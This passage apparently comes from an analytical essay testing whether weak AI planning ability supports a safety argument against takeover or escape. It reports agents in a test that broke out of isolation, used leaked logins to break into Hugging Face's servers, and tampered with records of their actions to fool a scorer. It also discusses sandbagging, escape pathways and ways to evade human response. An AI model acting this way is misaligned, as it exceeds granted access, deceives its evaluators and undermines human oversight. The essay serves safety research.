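Some recent papers give a misleading impression of current ability because they test old models. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got the best result for planning in advance, solving 77.5% of 40 solvable tasks. Most failures came from actions whose preconditions did not hold, such as lifting a block with another on top. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score from 57.5% to 77.5%, so a tester who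 left out that instruction would have underestimated it by 20 percentage points.

### Inconsistent errors and the "hot mess" paper

Research on how models fail might also support the safety argument. If a model's mistakes are inconsistent, it seems unlikely to stick to a harmful plan for long. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) developed a version of this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They did the work at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, and presented it at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

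They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Hägele and colleagues measured the share of a model's error that comes from variance, on a scale from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes follow no pattern. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on tasks that included science questions, programming and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. The share was larger when a model reasoned longer or took more actions, even when they compared long and short attempts at the same question.

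Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, the models' ability to identify the right target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

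The researchers inferred from these results that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They did not offer the same reassurance about bad goals that developers train into a system by mistake.

Error-incoherence can be high in a very competent system. Suppose an automatic test scores a program 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a model's code passes in a fraction *p* of runs. The error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so error-incoherence is *p*. A model that always fails the test has an error-incoherence of 0, and one that passes 99 times in 100 has an error-incoherence of 99%. If the task were to escape, the second model would be more dangerous.

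RobertM made this objection in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He gave the example of a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias, which would count as extremely incoherent even though it almost never erred. He also argued that larger models were equally or more coherent in most of the experiments, and that a small model that consistently fails to follow an algorithm does so because it lacks the skill, not because it has the wrong goal.

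One of the paper's authors conceded in a reply that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy, and the revised post by Hägele and colleagues calls the results only "a piece of evidence" about future failures. The author stood by the main inference that if a model did pursue a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, the goal would at least be unlikely to stay the same across copies and over time. But the author also said that the measure is separate from how self-consistent a model's successful runs are. This greatly weakens the results as support for a safety case, because an escape needs only one run that is coherent from start to finish. Inconsistency between runs would still give some protection against plans that need many copies of a system to pursue the same goal.

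*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the multiple-choice questions could explain why longer reasoning went with more varied answers. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the choices, while a long one can make more of them look plausible, so any model's answers would vary more with longer reasoning. This objection has less force for the programming tasks, which offered no list of answers.

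Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but rejects the governance lesson that organisations should concentrate on accidents. Kinne argues that the measure requires a known right answer, and many of the decisions that organisations worry about have none. Kinne also describes a kind of failure that the original paper's two categories miss, in which a model's outputs drift steadily away from the truth while staying consistent with one another.

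### What a puzzle score predicts

A model's score on one planning test is a poor guide even to its score on another. Valmeekam and colleagues noted that results on plain Blocksworld did not clearly predict results on the renamed version. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every task in Spanner, a domain about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, but only a third of the Sokoban tasks.

Scores on PlanningBench and on the task set by Corrêa and colleagues show some sign of a common factor. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within two points of each other on PlanningBench and solved nearly the same number of tasks in the other set, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than both on both tests. Three models are too few to establish a correlation. If the common factor is general reasoning ability, that weakens the safety argument, because a developer who improves a model's reasoning for ordinary work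 will also improve its planning.

A puzzle score is partial evidence about long-horizon execution, because a model has to keep track of the state for 200 steps to write a valid 200-step plan in one go. But every action in a puzzle has exactly the effect that the rules state, so the score doesn't measure whether the model would notice a failed action and repair the damage. The model also can't see the result of one action before choosing the next, as a working agent can. An agent that sees the box after every push doesn't need to count the squares in the corridor. A puzzle score can therefore underestimate long-horizon execution as easily as overestimate it. Time horizons measure it more directly (see *How long a finding of weak planning stays valid*).

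The tests leave out most of what makes strategic planning hard, namely missing information and people who respond to the plan. PlanningBench is more realistic than Blocksworld, but each of its problems still contains all the information needed to solve it, and nobody changes the problem while the model works on it.

Failing a formal planning test is informative only when the test is so easy that any competent schemer would pass it. Someone defending the argument could reply that formal planning is at least a necessary skill, because a system that can't plan when it knows everything surely can't plan when it knows little. I think most people would accept this for very easy puzzles, and it gave the argument some force in 2023, when GPT-4 failed most problems with five blocks or fewer. But the strongest models now pass the easy tests, and the reply doesn't work for hard puzzles, since even a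 practised fraudster might fail them.

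## Whether takeover or escape needs long planning

According to Premise 3, every open pathway to takeover or escape needs more planning ability than the system has shown. The premise is hard to defend for escape, because some pathways need only one well-timed act and others let a system succeed by trial and error. It is more plausible for a lasting takeover, which has to withstand people's efforts to undo it.

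The number of steps in a pathway is a poor guide to how much planning it needs. A long pathway can be easy if the system learns after each step whether it worked. If the system gets only one chance, even a short pathway can be very hard.

| Pathway | Planning it needs | Can trial and error replace foresight? |
|---|---|---|
| A single harmful act when an opportunity arises | Almost none | There is hardly any foresight to replace |
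| A chain of technical steps with feedback after each | Long-horizon execution, and plan generation a few steps ahead | Mostly, while failed tries are cheap |
| A plan supplied by a person | Long-horizon execution | The person provides the foresight |
| Many agents each doing a small part | Short-range plan generation by each agent, and a way to share results | Mostly, since all can use what one discovers |
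| A long covert campaign against people who respond | Strategic planning and long-horizon execution, plus hidden planning if people read the system's reasoning | Rarely, because a failed try warns the opponents |

### Single acts and borrowed plans

An AI agent that maintains a company's software might come across a password that lets it copy files to an outside server. Using the password takes one command. The agent has to recognise the opportunity, but it needs no plan and has little reasoning to hide.

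OpenAI describes a mild case in its technical report of August 2026. During a training run that May, an agent couldn't find a file it needed. It used a stranger's login token, exposed on the public internet, to search for the file on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data.

A system that can't plan ahead can still commit acts like this if it gets enough opportunities. Suppose an opportunity comes up once in 100,000 sessions and the system takes one in ten. A million sessions would then bring, on average, ten opportunities and one harmful act. The protection comes from how little a single act usually achieves, and hardly at all from weak planning. Copying a model's weights to another server isn't an escape until something runs them, and no single command gives a system lasting control over a government unless people have already given it great power.

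When a person supplies the plan, the system only has to carry it out. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps when given the plan. The person may not need to write the whole plan, only to help when the system gets stuck. Human help matters more for escape than for takeover, which by definition excludes people using AI to seize power for themselves. Anyone who wants a model to escape can help it do so (see *How scaffolds, tools and other agents supply missing planning*).

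### Technical steps with feedback

Breaking into a computer network takes many steps, but the attacker can usually tell at once whether a step worked. Suppose a break-in has 32 stages, and only one of five possible actions works at each stage. An attacker who knew nothing about the network and had to write the whole plan in advance would have to choose among more than 10^22 plans. With feedback after every action, the attacker needs at most 160 tries, and 96 on average.

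Foresight becomes valuable when tries are risky. In the figures below, every try, right or wrong, is assumed to have a fixed chance of alerting someone who ends the attempt.

| Chance that a try ends the attempt | Success by trial and error | Success if the system knows each right action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 97% |
| 1% | 38% | 72% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 19% |

A system with no foresight does nearly as well as one that knows every step if nobody watches the network closely, but it almost always fails if someone does. The calculation leaves out dead ends, actions that seem to work but make a later stage impossible. Dead ends would make foresight more valuable, as they do in Sokoban.

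The AI Security Institute has tested models on the separate skills a system would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The Institute cautioned that success in controlled tests does not mean that a model could replicate itself in real conditions. A system would also have to combine the skills, and if it needed five in a row, each with a 60% success rate and no retries, it would succeed about 8% of the time. Feedback could raise that rate by allowing the system to retry failed steps.

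Another of the Institute's tests, a simulated attack on a computer network, requires a model to link 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and in 6 of 10 in May. With only ten attempts a month, the increase could be luck. Even the April result is a problem for premise 3, because a system that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

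A simulation can't show how the model would do against a real security team looking for it. That could be the difference between the top and bottom rows of the table. To escape, a system that had broken into a network would still have to move its weights, pay for hardware and avoid notice. But a developer can no longer argue that a chain of a few dozen technical steps is beyond the best models.

### The Hugging Face incident

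The best available evidence about many agents each doing a small part is an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI gives its own account in a technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation. Their assignment did not cover events in May or after 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for those.

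The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were unintentionally impossible to break into through the specified flaw.

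About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

In May, agents in training had started leaving one another notes in a shared store of software packages. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic put the store out of service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the notes. It let the tests resume on 7 July.

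The next day, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message in the new store asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without using the specified flaws. They held back the flags because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each one. OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents could have received full marks immediately, but hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they imagined.

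The break-in at Hugging Face began as a side project. On 9 July, the agent that had started the message board noticed a restricted dataset on the site and asked whether anyone had a login. Another agent found working logins on the public internet on 10 July and posted them. Early the next morning, that agent discovered a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a server. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours from that point to gain administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines.

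About 700 agents took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked. Stealing answers seems to have been a weaker motive, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

The attack faded before the agents found what they were looking for. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved.

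This was at most a partial escape. The agents acted on other companies' computers without OpenAI's knowledge, but OpenAI could still shut the models down, and did so over the following days.

### Coordination without a plan

There was no plan to attack Hugging Face when the message board started. Agents posted their discoveries where hundreds of others could build on them, and each discovery led to the next move. The agent that asked for a login on 9 July didn't have to foresee how others would use one on 11 July.

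Some planning did develop during the operation. One agent with a large computing budget took over the notes of the board's founder and sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this agent. Yet it gave little priority to finding Hugging Face logins, and other agents coordinated the attack once the attack was under way. A tester who checked only whether any single agent could have planned the whole operation would have missed the danger.

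The board also made each failure less damaging to the group. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that the others could learn from the results. In the calculation about break-ins, one failed try ends the whole attempt, but here it ended only one agent's run, and the others kept the information. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

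Wijk and colleagues are cautious about how much the coordination achieved. The agents never found a general way past the scorer, and some of the joint work may have distracted them from their goal. The researchers also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the enormous record, and they warn that these AI readers may have overstated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were.

The agents were capable models, and many of them ran for days. The incident is therefore evidence that capable agents can carry out a long operation without planning it in advance. It is much weaker evidence about whether agents that fail at simple planning puzzles could do the same.

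The agents wrote out their reasoning, often very openly, and OpenAI did not act on it in time. The operation therefore did not depend on hidden planning.

The agents' poor judgement didn't make them safe either. They attacked a company to learn about a check that OpenAI had never set up. Better-informed agents would probably have submitted the flags and stopped. Such a blunder would lower an agent's score on a planning test, and the low score might wrongly reassure a developer.

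An operation can even continue across separate tests. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared store and used it to regain administrator access there. The earlier agents didn't need to plan for successors, because leaving useful material in the store was enough.

### Christiano's reading and a sceptical one

Paul Christiano used the incident as evidence in his Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he spoke for himself, not for OpenAI. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and that an individual could no more stop them than stop the US military.

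The introduction to the published lectures summarises his view that the agents followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but without two main escalations: they did not see people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) quotes his warning that future agents might treat people as "another obstacle" and start looking for ways to overcome them.

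Both missing escalations concern what the agents were trying to achieve, not how well they could plan. If Christiano is right, similar agents with different aims might have attempted a takeover, and weak planning would not have stopped them from trying. Whether they could have succeeded is a separate question, and his forecasts of success concern far stronger systems.

An OpenAI board member told an audience that the risk of a takeover within three years is high, and that the risk is meaningful even within six to twelve months. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance at about 50%. He acknowledged that no quantitative model or comparable set of past events supports such numbers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his figure for the coming year.

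In an interview the following week, Christiano gave a higher number, but for a different event. He estimated a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was referring to systems much better than people at almost everything, according to the interview as quoted by thezvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

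Such systems would not be weak planners, so someone could accept all of Christiano's numbers and still believe that a takeover requires excellent planning. His forecasts are a stronger objection to premise 6, because they imply that a finding of weak planning might soon be out of date.

Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who claim no special knowledge of AI, read the incident very differently and see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. In their account, training rewarded undetected cheating, and the agents used what they had learned when they faced impossible tasks. They say the agents did this with almost unlimited computing budgets, in a poorly secured environment, with the standard safeguards switched off. They compare such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits, and object to drawing conclusions about commercial models from the results.

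OpenAI's report supports part of this explanation. The research model had trained while agents were already using an unintended message board. But the explanation is about why the agents attacked, while premise 3 is about what they were able to do. An inability argument also can't rely on safeguards that OpenAI had switched off. If those safeguards would have prevented the attack, that supports a control argument. The harm to Hugging Face is also the same whether the agents learned their tactics in training or invented them.

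The essay's point about poor security is more helpful to someone defending premise 3, because how much planning a pathway needs depends on the obstacles along it. OpenAI's environment contained a shared store through which supposedly isolated agents could communicate, and a better design might have closed this pathway or made it far harder. But a developer can improve only its own test environment, not the security of every outside company its agents might reach, such as Hugging Face, whose servers were part of a working business.

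Breaking into computers also falls far short of ruling over people. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano argued in his second lecture that stronger systems could also run manipulation campaigns, create new weapons and take control of robots and other infrastructure. The July attack is evidence about AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but it is little evidence about these other abilities.

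### Surviving a human response

The best defence of premise 3 relies on that gap. A break-in succeeds once the attacker has the data, even if the victim shuts everything down an hour later. But a takeover succeeds only if people can't take back control once they notice, for example by cutting off electricity, disconnecting networks, arresting human helpers or rebuilding computers from clean copies.

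A system can't easily learn by trial and error to survive people's response to a takeover or escape attempt, because its first serious failure would trigger that response. It would have to predict what many different people would do, prepare for it in secret and adapt when they did something else. This takes very demanding strategic planning, and a system that was poor at it would probably fail.

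The system would also need to keep its own hardware running. Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* points out that an AI that killed everyone at once without a plan would also lose its power plants and data centres. To last, an AI would first have to secure electricity, repairs and replacement parts, either with people's help or with machines that could do the work.

The July agents' behaviour after Hugging Face locked them out fits this defence. One thought the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover. Another considered getting a new login, found that it lacked the necessary access and also waited. A third posted on the message board that its login no longer worked. None of the three had a good fallback. But agents that were only trying to get a better test score had little reason to try hard to regain access, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they could have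 resisted the lockout.

At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the stated purpose of this concealment was always to trick the automatic scorer, not people. The incident therefore provides little evidence, either way, about how well these models plan against human opponents.

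The defence assumes that people respond competently. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Twelve days after the first message on the July board, OpenAI discovered that its agents might be responsible for the attack. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The agents had not planned that confusion, and a takeover needs less planning when the response is slower and more confused.

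Christiano expects a capable system to create confusion on purpose. In his second lecture, as reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he described how it could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or technology companies. This is a good reason to doubt that the human response would work, but not to doubt premise 3, because setting governments, companies and the public against one another takes a great deal of strategic planning.

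A system that waits is a harder problem for the defence. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that behaves like today's models until people have deployed it almost everywhere and depend on it for most real work. This needs no long chain of actions, because people build up the system's power. The system still has to keep its purpose through repeated testing and retraining, avoid giving itself away and judge when to act. Waiting would be harder if untrained goals tend to drift, as a co-author of the "hot mess" paper expects. But planning tests don't measure whether goals are stable.

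The defence does much less to rule out escape. A copy of a model that runs quietly on a rented server doesn't have to defeat a human response if nobody knows it exists. It has to pay its bills and avoid attention, and it can recover from many small mistakes if none of them reveals what it is. A developer should therefore argue separately about escape and takeover, and about the pathways within each, as Anthropic has tried to do (see *How AI developers have used the argument in their risk reports*).

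This defence could also turn the inability argument into a control argument, because it depends on people trying to stop the system. It remains an inability argument only because a takeover, by definition, can't be reversed by people. The defence can therefore include what society as a whole would do once the danger was obvious. If a developer also relies on its own staff to notice the danger early, it has to show that they would. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert, traced it to agents using a shared store as a message board, and let the test continue.

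## Why a failed planning test may not show inability

Premise 4 is that the tests drew out nearly the best performance the system can give. Passing a test proves that the model has the ability, but how strongly a failure suggests inability depends on how reliably the test would reveal the ability if the model had it.

Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some planning ability. If the test would reveal that ability 80% of the time when it is present, the reviewer should still put the chance at about 17% after a failure. For a failure to lower the chance to 1%, the test would have to reveal the ability about 99% of the time. Ten more attempts with similar prompts don't achieve this if the same flaw spoils all of them.

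### Other explanations for a failure

The elicitation gap has several causes, and each calls for a different check.

A poor prompt or answer format is the easiest explanation for a failed test to rule out. A single instruction can make a large difference, as it did for GPT-4o. The best method also varies between models. In *LEAD*'s puzzle experiments, most models did best when they produced one move at a time from a fresh prompt, but GPT-5.2 did better on larger puzzles when it could write as many moves as it liked before starting afresh. Evaluators can check for this by trying many prompts, formats and settings and counting the best result instead of the average.

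A model may also fail because it had too little computation or too little room for its answer. A tester can check this by raising these limits in stages. If the score is still rising at the highest limits tested, the failure does not establish what the model is unable to do. *LEAD* ran GPT-5.2 and o4-mini at low reasoning effort, so their failures in that paper do not show the most they can do.

A model that hasn't been fine-tuned for a task may have most of the skills it needs but never combine them in the way the test requires. Evaluators can check for this by training the model on solved examples and then testing it on new ones.

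Models rarely refuse to solve block puzzles, but refusals become a problem as tests get more realistic. A model asked to plan a break-in may refuse openly, or it may give a useless answer that looks like inability. Testers can read the transcripts, use a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, or set a harmless task with the same structure, such as moving files between their own servers.

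A model may fail a planning test because the task is flawed, as with the impossible targets in ExploitGym. Before attributing a failure to the model, a tester should have a person or a program solve every task and confirm that the marking accepts correct solutions.

Sandbagging is the hardest explanation to exclude, because the model would be failing the test deliberately. Balesni and colleagues list three ways to argue that it isn't happening. A developer can argue that the model is incapable of it, monitor the model's reasoning for signs that it intends to sandbag, or take measures that would prevent it.

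Balesni and colleagues warn that a developer can't argue that a model is incapable of sandbagging when testing for abilities that sandbagging requires. A developer who says that the model plans too badly to fake a bad plan is using the test's result to defend the test, which is close to circular. Sandbagging may also take very little planning, since a model can fail a puzzle by making one illegal move on purpose. Imitating a weaker model consistently across hundreds of tests would be much harder.

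Balesni and colleagues also suggest testing a series of models with steadily increasing general ability. If a larger model suddenly does no better than a smaller one, the tester has a reason to investigate. This requires that the models differ only in size and computation and that planning ability grows predictably, which it has not always done. When performance can jump as much as it did from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, a tester could hardly tell whether a model that shows no jump lacks the ability or is hiding it.

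### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A dispute that began in June 2025 shows how difficult it is to separate these explanations even when nobody suspects sandbagging. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models that reason at length before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers, who worked at Apple, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

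- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg to help. A larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^*n* − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers, *n* of each, swap sides along a line with one empty space. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** A number of actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
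- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks, as in Blocksworld.

Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move, and the models could not use tools.

Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then fell to nearly zero at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, which need 255 moves, and at three pairs in River Crossing, which need only 11. Near that point, the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. If they were right, the results would strongly support the argument from weak planning, since a larger token budget would not have prevented the failures.

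Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen objected that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much a model could write. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks takes roughly 330,000 tokens, and a model in someone else's replication wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, they nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for a firm estimate.

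Output length cannot explain the whole collapse. The solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the budget. Lawsen conceded that models failed well before they reached the limit and suggested that they had cut their answers short. But Shojaee and colleagues point out in the revised version of their paper that models usually made an illegal or wrong move at around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten disks. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list of moves.

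The objection to River Crossing was clearly right. Shojaee and colleagues had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, which are impossible to solve, and had counted every attempt at them as a failure. They have since dropped those cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They maintain that the finding still holds because models had already failed with three pairs.

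Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World prompt had required the shortest solution, although the checking program accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding a valid one. The prompt printed in the revised paper requires only a sequence of moves.

A single setting can greatly affect a model's test results. In an experiment added to the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out bad luck as a cause of failure by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. The model failed almost completely on Blocks World with four blocks, although it solved 44.1% at the ordinary setting.

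### What replications found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each setting. They used only solvable versions of River Crossing. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, which Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs, so failure at three pairs was a weakness of particular models. Gemini found five pairs with a three-person boat hardest, probably because that version has very few solutions.

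Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini on the Tower of Hanoi, asking for only a few moves at a time so that no answer would be long. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often repeating legal moves without making progress. The researchers inferred that the failures came partly from limits in the model's reasoning.

However, splitting up the answer doesn't reduce the number of moves the model has to get right. A model with 99% accuracy per move and independent errors would solve the puzzle about 28% of the time with seven disks, about 8% with eight and almost never with ten. It would seem to lose the ability at around eight disks, even though its accuracy per move was the same at every size.

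Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, give a more detailed account of such a collapse in accuracy. They tested two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1 with about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing lists. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled the disks randomly to prevent recall and gave the model a simple rule for finding each move, but accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

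They propose that small errors build up in the attention mechanism, the part of a model that selects which earlier text to use, until they push the model to a wrong word. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate *r* and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*r* × *c*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at one length would succeed about 44% of the time at twice that length and 13% at four times. The corresponding figures for independent errors are 81% and 66%. A steep fall can therefore come from steady noise, without any point at which reasoning breaks down.

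The formula fitted nearly all of Raju and Netrapalli's data, but a good fit doesn't prove the mechanism. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspect the model uses different methods at different lengths, and the formula did fit once they made the model follow one method. Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini.

Shojaee and colleagues had also observed that supplying an algorithm doesn't prevent the collapse, but they interpreted this as a failure to follow logical steps. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models evidently have the plan, since they follow it correctly for many moves, and that the failures are in execution.

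The Checker Jumping experiment is inconclusive. Shojaee and colleagues supplied an algorithm that tries possible moves and backtracks when stuck, so the model still had to search for a solution. *LEAD* supplied the optimal strategy instead. With that strategy and a scaffold that looked a few moves ahead, o4-mini solved puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, which take 195 moves. In Shojaee and colleagues' tests, accuracy collapsed at about four of each colour, or 24 moves. Those tests used different models and no scaffold, so the strategy explains only part of the difference.

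### What remains of the finding

Even much stronger language models still lose accuracy when they have to write out a long, exact sequence without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on a reasoning task built from circuits of adjustable depth. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 out of 10 problems at depth 15 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6 out of 10, but at depth 127 each solved 3 out of 100. When the models could run code, their accuracy fell far less.

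Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools, comparing their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand to show that they understand. That is a sensible way to study reasoning, but a safety case concerns what the system can get done. A system that can't list 32,767 moves but can write a ten-line program to generate them has solved the problem. A developer could withhold the tools, but the argument would then depend on that control rather than on the system's inability. The million-step task that agents in a scaffold completed without an error was also a Tower of Hanoi, with 20 disks (see *How scaffolds, tools and other agents supply missing planning*).

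The surviving result is therefore about long-horizon execution without tools. It provides little evidence of weak plan generation and none about strategic planning.

### Models built to hide an ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied whether testers could recover an ability that a model was hiding. They trained models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

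A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore a hidden skill fully. Fine-tuning on one hidden skill could also restore others, even some that had a different password. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only reward good answers, training still often worked, but less reliably. They warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who write the demonstrations.

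*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) made the hidden skill harder to recover by training models so that their internal processing is disrupted when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts still recovered the skill, but steering (altering the model's internal activity while it runs) did not. When the hidden skill was writing code, only fine-tuning recovered it from these models. Writing a plan is more like writing code than choosing among four answers, so a failed planning test is weak evidence of inability if the developer tried only prompting.

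In the AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Looking only at the models' answers failed when a sandbagging model imitated a weaker one well. Training recovered the hidden skill much more effectively, and a single correct demonstration was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance.

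The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This is a serious problem when the training is used to detect deception, but it matters little when assessing a claim of inability. If one demonstration is enough to make a model succeed, the developer can't claim that the ability was out of reach, whether or not the model was hiding it.

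In all three studies, people had trained the models to underperform. No model had chosen to do so for its own reasons or was trying to resist retraining. The testers also knew roughly which skill might be missing. The skills hidden in Greenblatt and colleagues' study and in *The Elicitation Game*, such as answering questions, doing mathematics and writing short programs, are easier to demonstrate than a plan that unfolds over weeks.

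### Why fine-tuning is the strongest check, and where it fails

Clymer and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning (training a model to reproduce worked examples) the gold standard for inability arguments. Balesni and colleagues explain why. Suppose a tester draws two sets of problems at random from the same source, trains a model on solutions to one set and tests it on the other. A model that does well on the training problems would find it very hard to fail the test problems on purpose, because nothing distinguishes them from the training problems.

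This reasoning works well for single questions but is weaker for tasks with many steps. During training, the model learns to produce step 51 from a demonstrator's first 50 steps. During the test, it has to continue from its own first 50 steps, which may look quite different. A capable model might recognise its own writing, realise that it is no longer in training and start to underperform. Balesni and colleagues regard it as an open question whether advanced models could do this.

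An honest model can fail in the same way. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained two small, older models, T5 and GPT-2, on the four puzzles from the Apple study. T5 learned to solve many Blocks World problems, including ones larger than those in its training set. On River Crossing, both models learned to predict the training examples well but solved no puzzles. The models may have been too small for River Crossing, but the result shows that good progress during fine-tuning doesn't prove a model has learned to carry out the whole task.

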